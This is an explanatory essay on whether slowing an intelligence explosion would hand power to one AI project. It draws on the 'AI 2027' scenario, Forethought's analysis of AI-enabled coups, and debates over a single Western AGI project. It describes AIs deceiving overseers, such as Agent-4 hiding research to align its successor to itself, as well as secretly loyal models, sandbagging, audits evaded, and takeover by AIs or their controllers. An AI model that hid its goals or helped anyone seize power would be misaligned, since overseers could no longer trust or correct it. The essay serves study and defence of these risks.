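# Whether slowing an intelligence explosion would concentrate dangerous power in one project

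## How a slowdown ends in rule by committee in the "AI 2027" scenario

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Each system is a better researcher than the one before, so the next arrives sooner. This could quickly lead to superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Many people therefore want a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI progress, from a few months' delay by one company to an international agreement lasting years. But some ways of slowing down would leave the most capable AI with one company, government or committee, which might then use it to seize power.

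*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this worry with a month-by-month scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published it. *AI 2027* expresses the speed-up of research as a multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI models, and automated researchers do not make chips arrive faster. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress only about fivefold, according to the web edition (AI Futures Project, *AI 2027*).

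Real companies in late 2026 are near the bottom of this scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate rests on ratings by the company's own models, and it doesn't measure how much Claude speeds up the work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, AI help had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Claude is also getting better at judging what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step at difficult points 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

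Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. Still, nobody reports a speed-up close to tenfold, and the scenario did not predict one by now. Its fictional company reaches a speed-up of 1.5 times in early 2026 and about 3 times in January 2027.

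The case for slowing down is mostly about higher multipliers. At a multiplier of 50, a year of algorithmic progress takes about a week, while the people checking the systems still think at human speed. Anthropic has argued, as The Decoder reported, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that institutions and research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) can keep up. The company fears that rare alignment failures could compound as AI systems build their successors, until people lose control. Kokotajlo gave five reasons for a slowdown in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026. In rising order of concern, they are misuse by weak actors, mass unemployment, a third world war, concentration of power and loss of control. He therefore wants a slowdown partly to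 stop power from concentrating, but the slowdown in "AI 2027" ends with a committee in charge of everything.

### From the vote to the merger

The story forks in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has about 20% of the world's AI compute and a system, Agent-4, that does almost all of its research. OpenBrain has a two-month lead over its Chinese rival DeepCent, which has absorbed China's other AI efforts and has 10% of the compute.

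Then a whistleblower leaks a memo in which OpenBrain researchers argue that Agent-4 may be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The government is already uneasy about job losses and the power of a private company. Before any slowdown begins, it amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead, unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the second, two members change their minds and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

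In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies about the system's past research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and their contradictions show that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries in order to align the next system to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, restarts older models and builds a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see it plotting. It multiplies the pace of research by about 20, whereas Agent-4 could multiply it by 70. OpenBrain has therefore spent October training a weaker model than it had in September, while DeepCent has carried on.

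According to the AI Futures Project, White House officials drew up a contingency plan in August in case America's lead came under threat. They would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain. In November the President carries out a version of this plan. He shuts down the frontier projects of the five leading American rivals and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. (A frontier project is an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable in existence.) Another 20% of the world's compute stays in American hands outside OpenBrain, because it sits in small clusters, serves critical uses or is too hard to secure.

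The rivals' leaders go along with the merger because they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does, want to keep some power, and get places in the merged project. The scenario assumes a lot of cooperation from them. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a note that the merger works politically and legally only because these leaders cooperate, accepting token payments and filing no lawsuits.

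OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and the effort to protect that lead brings centralisation, the reduction of a country's frontier projects to one. Neither step is automatic. OpenBrain loses ground because it slows down alone; if DeepCent had slowed at the same rate, the gap would not have changed. A theft or a Chinese breakthrough could also have triggered the merger, since the August plan was not specific to slowdowns. Pooled compute is so attractive in the story because AIs now do all the research on both sides. A brilliant human team can no longer make up for a shortage of chips, which leaves the side with five times as many in a strong position.

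The slowdown sets OpenBrain back about three months. By January 2028 its new model, Safer-2, roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October. China, afraid that the American advantage in compute will eventually prove decisive, wants a mutual slowdown. Diplomats consider a pause, a joint international project and an inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one, but choose none of them because neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other's promises. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. Its AI offers the President three strategies, including a deal with China, and he chooses to race for victory. In April, when the project is about to let its AIs advance beyond human understanding, some of the alignment staff beg for more time. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is too close, and nobody uses the extra compute to lengthen the slowdown.

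### The committee's rules

The merger leaves a small group with authority over the most powerful technology in the world, and some of its members begin to fantasise about taking over. The obvious method is to tamper with the model spec, the document that sets out how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. A few executives and security staff could give the AIs a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than those they appear to serve. Nobody tries it. Some of the people who could do it have scruples, and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The new models' reasoning is also readable, which makes a secret loyalty easier to detect.

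The would-be plotters wait, and the committee formalises its power. It has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies it absorbed, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the model spec. Orders that the committee formally approves outrank those of individual project leaders, which outrank those of everyone else on the project. The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Every member, with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of all interactions with the models, so that nobody can get a superintelligence's help in plotting against the others. Consumers' interactions are exempt, but consumers do not have the most powerful models.

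All of these rules protect committee members from one another, and it is unclear whether they would stop a determined President or chief executive. None of them gives Congress, the courts or voters any power over the committee. In the scenario, the members ask whether there should be safeguards against the committee itself, but they mostly avoid the question because they have more pressing business.

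By March 2028, an election year, the project's AI could be the best campaign adviser in history. The committee members support different candidates, and their shared logs prevent anyone from using the AI secretly to help one side. Some argue that the government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, since the public would benefit. Others point out that the same argument applies to the challengers. The committee agrees to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly for fear of a whistleblower. In September the committee includes the President and several allies, with few supporters of the opposition, but the vote for equal access still holds. The opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI. The Vice President, who is running for President, answers that Congress would be too slow, and most of the public accepts this.

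The Vice President easily wins an election that stays fair only because enough committee members vote to keep it fair. Even so, the election is not perfectly clean. In May the project releases a smaller superhuman model to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Because AI is voters' top concern, those instructions are unlikely to have a neutral effect on the campaign.

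By 2030 disease and poverty are declining, and most countries have joined a world government branded as the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States. Even the richest tycoons rank below the tiny committee that controls the AIs. An appendix to "AI 2027" argues that this arrangement would not last, because the public would eventually understand who holds power and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up power or use its AIs to subvert democracy. The appendix calls both outcomes plausible and suggests that the members would probably have settled the matter privately among themselves in 2028.

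The AI Futures Project's own summary of the scenario is blunter, and puts this stage under the heading "OpenBrain Committee takeover". The superintelligence gives the committee excellent advice on furthering its members' own goals, and the world does well because the committee happens to use its power in largely good ways. The 80,000 Hours podcast page describes the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The scenario itself is less definite, since the committee might still hand control to Congress.

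### How the ending was received

"AI 2027" shows a possible route from a slowdown to rule by committee, but it is not evidence of how likely that route is. The slowdown ending is a particularly poor guide to the odds because of how it was written. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, by asking at each point what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, which includes the merger and the committee, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that they assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly produce it. The scenario as a whole is a considered guess, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

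An appendix to "AI 2027" states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. "AI 2027" favors the vote to slow down over the vote to race, but it rejects many of the choices that follow and acknowledges making optimistic assumptions about alignment. Kokotajlo was harsher in the interview. He called the ending an "incredibly terrifying path" on which things could go wrong at every point, and said that it depicts humanity getting quite lucky. He also said that a significant group of people at the AI companies are in effect working towards it, because they want to win the race and use their lead to work on safety at the end. He preferred domestic regulation and international deals, which his group has since worked out in "AI 2040: Plan A".

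Kokotajlo does not blame the slowdown alone for leaving so few people in control. He told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that without international coordination, one to five companies would run a handful of superintelligent systems, and if alignment worked, between one and 100 people would choose those systems' values. He proposed letting everyone vote on the values. The committee in the scenario discusses a similar idea, a model spec that balances everybody's interests equally, but drops it.

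Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found only the race ending realistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms wrote that the slowdown ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles" but has real value as an exercise in hope. Harms expects no clear front-runner, because staff, gossip and published results keep the leading Western companies close together. If that is right, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American rivals even before China became a factor. Harms also expects a country that rolls back its models to be overtaken, and thinks only a global moratorium would be likely to work.

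Harms finds an oversight committee plausible, as well as half-nationalisation through defence contracts, and praises the detail with which "AI 2027" explores power inside the merged project. But Harms thinks employees' loyalty to their own companies and bosses would be a major obstacle to any merger. Harms finds the calm election the least believable part. With the government so deeply involved in AI, Harms expects Donald Trump to try for a third term, and expects the attempt either to break up the cooperation the committee depends on or to end with the President using the AIs to get himself re-elected.

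## The case that a single project invites a coup

A president who used AI to keep himself in office, as Harms fears, would be staging an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, published the most detailed account of this danger, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

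Their argument starts with rulers' dependence on other people. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely suffer one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Soldiers' expectations of each other matter more than the number who back a coup. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson cited Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters win by convincing the army that they have already won. Because soldiers don't want to end up on the losing side, a tenth of the army can take over if the rest believe that everyone else has accepted the new regime.

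The next premise is Forethought's forecast that AI will eventually surpass top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and will control robots that can replace soldiers. A leader could then do without the people who might refuse to help. Davidson's point about the tenth of the army would still hold, because 10% of a robot army would be enough for a coup if it secretly obeyed a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A military regime in Ghana once gave up power because the rest of society would not cooperate, but strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force once machines could do the strikers' work.

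### Three ways to do without supporters

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is singular loyalty, an AI workforce openly built to obey one leader or a small group. Many people will press for military and government AI that follows the law, so singular loyalty is not the default. But leaders will want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, long before anyone plans a coup, and a head of state can argue that he is already commander-in-chief. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal only to the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it. A war scare would make it harder to insist on safeguards. Even well-meaning designers would struggle to specify what a military AI should do when the president, Congress and the courts disagree about what is legal.

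The would-be plotters in "AI 2027" considered using secretly loyal AIs. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a chief executive whose AIs have replaced most of his research staff, because no other human would need to know. Each generation of AI could pass the loyalty on to the next, until it reached systems that the armed forces use. Forethought's report concedes that doing this to a prominent AI system today without anyone noticing would be very difficult. Davidson adds that someone might invent a better test five years later and find the loyalty in a stored copy of the model. He also argues that a real automated military would be a complicated mix of hundreds of specialised systems, which might be very hard for one AI to control covertly.

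The remaining factor, exclusive access, means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. It could matter even if the army used no AI. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading project and government mergers could all leave fewer frontier projects. Security rules and automation could also limit how many people in each project can use its best models. Those few would have superhuman help with election campaigns, legal loopholes, hacking and weapons design. Davidson is less sure that this would be enough for a coup by itself. He expects a leader would mainly use such help to get loyal systems into the army and the government.

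The risk factors for a coup reinforce one another. Openly obedient AIs can build secretly loyal successors, and secretly loyal AIs can give their master exclusive access to their best work while misleading everyone else. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional "Project Prometheus". In 2030 the US government centralises frontier AI under Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has the AIs make all their successors secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation is advanced enough to notice, and the military deploys the systems. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots loyal to Reeves surround the White House.

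### Why one project would be worse than several

Forethought sees a serious risk even with several equally capable companies, but gives three reasons why a single project would be worse:

- **Nobody else could audit it.** The project would know far more than any outsider about how to hide a loyalty and how to find one. Its own audits would be unreliable, because the AIs that carried them out might have the same loyalty.
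- **It would have less reason to share.** A company with competitors has to offer its best models to win customers. A monopolist can keep them to itself.
- **Everyone would depend on it.** If the government and the military got all their AI from one supplier, a hidden loyalty or a security flaw would affect all of their systems at once.

Davidson thinks having even two projects would help a lot. They could audit each other's models, and the military could use models from both. His example is a robot that an OpenAI system controls and an Anthropic system can shut down, so a plotter would have to corrupt both systems.

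Filan asked whether arms manufacturers had ever used their own weapons to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case and offered two explanations. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and the military trains those soldiers. The military also buys from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a single AI project would remove the second.

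How hard a project is to audit depends less on the number of projects than on how far ahead it is of its nearest rival. A company that is years ahead of four competitors would be almost as hard to audit as a monopoly. A slowdown by the leader could make a coup harder, because rivals could catch up and check the leader's work. In "AI 2027", the merger removes this check by shutting down the American rivals.

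### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Researchers have begun to test audits by planting hidden goals in models and asking others to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what it was hiding. Three teams found the goal, which was to exploit flaws in how the model was scored during training.

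*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which auditors tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, as a secretly loyal AI might do to conceal its abilities. The auditors could not identify these models from the models' answers alone. The contest had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate, and contests like this are hard to repeat because auditors who know the answer cannot take part again.

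To get a larger sample, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

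The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another AI write many varied prompts for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A stronger investigator would probably do better today. But Haiku 4.5 was probably more capable than the models it was auditing, whereas the auditors of a single leading project would have a weaker AI than the project itself.

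*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the closest experiment to Forethought's worry, which tested models that were secretly loyal to one politician. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew whom to suspect, and little even then, but checking the training data did turn up suspicious examples. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors see the training data and the model's internals, and ideally the code and development records too. In a secretive central project, the people with the most to hide might decide who gets that access.

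### Coup-proofing a central project

Forethought does not reject centralisation outright, since it might reduce other risks. Governments should "avoid centralisation altogether unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", and should "coup-proof" any plans for a central project. In particular, such a project should have:

- as little centralisation as possible, with a public-private partnership in preference to nationalisation, and several organisations selling access to its systems;
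- oversight by several government bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries;
- formal rules that AI must follow the law, that nobody may use it for personal or party political gain, and that several parties must have access to frontier capabilities;
- checks and balances among its senior officials, so that no individual can decide too much alone.

Other safeguards apply to every frontier project. Developers should train their AIs to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around security. They should log and review how people use the models, divide development among separate teams, and protect the models from tampering, even by the chief executive. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and a designated team should test the defences by trying to plant them. Whistleblowers need protection. The military should use AI from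 several suppliers, and nobody should control enough military AI to stage a coup alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes similar safeguards, including specialised internal audits, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a response plan for power grabs inside the project.

Forethought acknowledges a real risk that a powerful leader would remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they are worthwhile, partly because many leaders would try a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. Some safeguards are also hard for one side to remove alone, such as the terms of service in a contract between a government and an AI company. This protection would be much weaker in a nationalised project, because the government would control both sides of the contract.

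### How the "AI 2027" committee would fare

The oversight committee in the slowdown ending does best against secret loyalties, because the model spec needs joint approval and the AIs' reasoning is readable. Its ban on AIs helping with unapproved changes to their successors' goals is also important. Without it, AI 2027 explains, a chief executive with open authority over the AIs could order them to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, and this would probably be legal.

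Readable reasoning, however, is a temporary protection. By February 2028 the project relies on Safer-3, whose reasoning people can no longer follow, so they have to trust the older Safer-2 to check it. The committee's rules may also arrive too late. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a variation on the original scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive has a secret loyalty to himself planted in the company's AIs in August 2027, before the government creates its committee. The committee's members think they share control of the AIs, which really serve him. As part of the coup, the AIs help persuade the government to merge the American projects, because the rivals' AIs limit what they can do undetected. The rival chief executives demand an audit by their own AIs, but OpenBrain's system passes because it is too advanced for them to find the loyalty.

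The committee's shared logs prevent any one member from having exclusive access, but they don't help outsiders. Outsiders can't read the logs or use the best models, except that the two parties get equal access to campaign advice. Forethought proposes sharing AI's strategic abilities with the public where possible. Where that isn't possible, it proposes giving access to auditors, many employees and legislators from several parties, or at least letting them monitor how the project uses those abilities.

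Putting a committee in charge does not solve the problem of singular loyalty, because the AIs are still openly loyal to a group of ten to twenty people. Forethought warns that if widely deployed superhuman AIs defer completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Courts interpret the law, but they are not given that kind of power. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, the military would be unlikely to support it, but fully deferential AIs would obey a committee that made the same claim.

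### How likely is a coup?

Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% when Filan asked, but called the number "very made up". His estimate for a takeover by AI itself is about the same. He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence with few effective checks on their leaders. He is less sure that a leader would do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty in the AI, or that the plan would work. As a rough illustration, he gave two such steps a 40% chance each, for a combined 16%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or the government might attempt a coup.

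Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over. Neither they nor Davidson estimated how much a single project would add to the risk. A government would need that estimate to weigh the risk of centralisation against its benefits.

Filan also offered a reason for optimism. An AI that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive could also hide goals of its own, so a plotter who trusted it with an army might hand power to a misaligned AI. The heads of AI companies already have comfortable lives, so even a 5% chance of that should deter them from attempting a coup.

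Davidson doubted this, because a company could have much better tests than outside auditors, and so have good reason to trust an AI that had fooled everyone else. He also expected people to be able to create secret loyalties before AIs can hide their own goals unaided. But he conceded that a plotter would want to spread his AI through the military faster than competitors spread theirs, and that a real fear of misalignment might stop him. A president who mistakenly trusted a misaligned robot army could still carry out a coup, but would then lose power to the AIs. The AI Futures Project notes that the AIs would behave the same way whether they were loyal to the plotter or using him, and suggests that this might deter some people. It would probably most deter cautious people, who are the least likely to attempt a coup.

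A stronger objection to the case against centralisation is that several projects under one government may offer little protection from that government. Davidson told AXRP that a few competing companies might be in a weak position to refuse if the executive demanded AI without safeguards. A president with enough political power to put all military robots under his personal command could also carry out a coup openly, without having better AI than everyone else and regardless of how many companies had supplied the software. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could carry less risk of a coup than the status quo, because companies and the executive currently face so few constraints. He would still prefer several well-regulated projects to either.

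Having several suppliers mainly protects against secret loyalties, shared security flaws and ambitious chief executives. Protection from a head of state depends more on who commands the AI: whether large military operations need several officers' approval, whether courts can veto unlawful orders, and whether legislators can see how the government uses AI. A country could have all or none of these protections whether it has one central project or five competing companies. The AI Futures Project expects a government-coordinated slowdown to make a takeover by a chief executive less likely, because officials would watch what the companies do internally. But if those officials also gained command of the AI, the threat of a coup would move from the company to the government.

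## The case for central control, and whether racing concentrates power more

Having several projects does little to restrain a head of state who commands the AI, and merging them might have benefits. A single project would have no domestic rivals to race. It could use its lead to work on safety, guard its models more closely and halt on the order of a single body.

The best-known calls for a national AI project were meant to speed up AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly every intellectual task. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan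 Project to race to AGI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, replied that such a race would be suicidal. Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model but also wanted America to win.

Others want public control for reasons that have little to do with speed. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that public ownership could align the companies' models with democratic values instead of profits. The question became more pressing in early 2026, when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

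### What a single project could prevent

A lead gives a project time to slow down only if rivals can't steal its models. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude from more than 100 interviews that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company in the United States. One researcher told them that colleagues jokingly called their employer the leading Chinese AI lab. On this view, America has no lead until it secures the companies, because a rival could steal the newest model while the project paused to test it. The published report is partly redacted, so readers can't check all of the evidence.

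Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, want a national project to have purpose-built secure data centres. They also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But they stress the need for speed against China rather than proposing a slowdown, and they would use the project's early capabilities to disrupt rival projects.

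A more directly relevant argument is that central control could make pausing easier. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was outpacing it. A sole government project could draw up one list of dangerous capabilities that trigger a halt, without fearing that a careless domestic rival would gain from ignoring it. Foreign rivals would still put pressure on the project to keep going. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether to centralise.

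Another argument comes from a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's essay for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and a bad draw does more harm than a good one can undo, because killing or threatening people is easier than protecting them. If each project had an independent 5% chance of producing a disastrous system, the risk would be 5% with one project and about 23% with five.

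One author answered that a single good project might save the rest by finding and sharing a way to align AI, or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power. Five projects have more chances to do this than one. The author expected that, for the next few years, this benefit would outweigh the drawbacks of having several projects, but thought this could reverse once AI was superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. This is a large concession, because an intelligence explosion would quickly produce such AI. In a later exchange, after companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers had kept using them, both sides had less faith in market pressure. The author still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

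A single project is also easier to stop, because fewer people have to agree. But a body can have the power to halt AI development without owning the AI. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that several projects could continue, each needing a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. The commenter who used the urn analogy thought such deep regulation was effectively centralisation. But the two differ greatly in the danger of a coup, because a licensing body has no superhuman AI of its own with which to seize power.

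### Racing, power and theft

Davidson and Hadshar compared one Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and security. Merging the American companies into one project would end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could curb that race without a merger. Competition can also help safety, since it gives companies a reason to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

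The effect on the race with China is much less clear. Pooled compute could lengthen America's lead, which would leave more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, and might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could make the merged project slower than its compute suggests. Some commenters expected a large slowdown for this reason, and a co-author replied that bureaucratic delay would not be targeted at the risks.

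If a government justifies a merger as the way to beat China, its leaders may also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. That is roughly what happens in "AI 2027", where OpenBrain gets its rivals' compute and then refuses to give its alignment staff more time.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that centralisation would concentrate power dangerously. Besides removing competitors and reducing public access, it would tie the project more closely to the government. There is only one president, and the White House can work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them. Rules could require a central project to sell access and accept outside checks, but without competitors it would do so only while the rules lasted. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had enormous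 power. If America would otherwise dominate the world, a merger that slowed it down could spread power more evenly by leaving China with more, but they give this possibility little weight.

Security was the most disputed point. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and would get more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could even be harder to protect than several smaller ones. One author gave the example of a government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with a project of 1,000.

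Commenters replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. One supposed that hackers had a 50% chance of breaking into a central project, but only a 33% chance against each of three companies because they had to divide their efforts. They would still have a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. To match the central project's security, each company would have to reduce the hackers' chance to about 21%. The figures are invented and the calculation assumes the attacks are independent, but it shows that dividing the hackers' efforts may not be enough to make three companies as secure as one central project.

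One of the authors accepted that a single project would probably be more secure, but thought what mattered was whether several could be secure enough. The author expected that the US government could protect two to five projects to the second-highest level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps to the highest. If that is right, security is a reason to prefer a few well-protected projects to many, but a much weaker reason to have only one.

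Davidson and Hadshar's best guess was that centralisation is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. They were very uncertain, and their firmest advice was that nobody should be confident it would be good. Their guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought that catastrophe likely might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to avoid it, but only if centralisation really did reduce racing. They also thought that how well a project is run matters much more than how many projects there are.

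### Limiting what a central project may do

Another comment under Davidson and Hadshar's essay proposed a compromise, a "Pre-Training Project". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, before further training adapts it to particular uses. One project would do this for the whole West and test the models for catastrophic risks. The rules would ban it from almost everything else, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its AI for political lobbying. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. Western companies would no longer race to pre-train bigger models, although the race with China might continue.

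The comment acknowledged that it was unclear whether rules could limit the project's power in this way. One obvious gap is that the proposal lets the project train its models to do AI research, so in an intelligence explosion the project would control the most valuable use of AI. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training might also pass into every company's products. Competition between the companies would offer little protection unless they could inspect how the project had trained the model.

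*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes more checks inside the project. A board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve large training runs and decide which research the AIs could do. The most important decisions would need a supermajority. Members could be appointed in the same way as those of the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats.

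Under the same plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though a longer halt would need approval from someone more senior. Staff could contest decisions anonymously through a representative. The project would also limit how much its own AIs could speed up research. Its plans for responding to a coup attempt by insiders might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

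These measures mostly restrict the development of new models and their use in research, but a plotter might need only the models that already exist. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps the board out of decisions about using AI for strategic purposes so that the board doesn't become too powerful itself. The president, acting alone, could order a halt to training, but the board would have no matching power to stop a president from misusing a finished model. Military intervention would also be an unreliable last resort if the armed forces already depended on the project's AI. The paper treats the wider risks of concentrated power as beyond its scope.

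### How speed widens a lead

A central project looks much worse compared with several evenly matched companies than compared with a race that one company wins outright. In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said that letting AIs improve themselves as fast as they can is "also a power grab". He argued that even if the AIs remained perfectly obedient, the chief executive who controlled them might be able to take over the country.

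Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen on a global scale. The first project to build AGI chooses whom its systems obey, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might be able to automate almost the entire economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then be a world government in practice. A private company is less likely than a state to gain this much power, because its own government can monitor it and take control of it.

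The possibility that the winner ends up governing the world strengthens the case for a central project run by a coalition of democracies. This would be safer than a project run by a single company or president, because the other members could resist a member that turned authoritarian. Forethought suggests giving each country a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation. But countries outside the coalition might steal its models or attack it, so the coalition would need to share the benefits with them and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty. Forethought offers these as tentative reasons to prefer some kinds of project, and does not conclude that such a project would be desirable overall.

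Governments could also restrain the leading project without merging it with others. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and perhaps to sell its rivals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of systems trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. They think measures like these could make total domination by one project very unlikely if implemented well.

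Slowing down could also reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, two months behind. At the normal pace, the leader is two months of ordinary research ahead. If AI makes research 20 times faster, as Safer-1 does in "AI 2027", the same two-month lead equals 40 months of ordinary research. At Agent-4's pace, 70 times normal, it equals 140 months, or almost 12 years.

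The calculation assumes the leader keeps up its pace for the full two months and the rival doesn't steal or copy its work. It also covers only algorithms, so the gap in overall AI progress would be about half as large. The practical advantage could be smaller still if ideas become harder to find, or if factories and armies are slow to use better AI.

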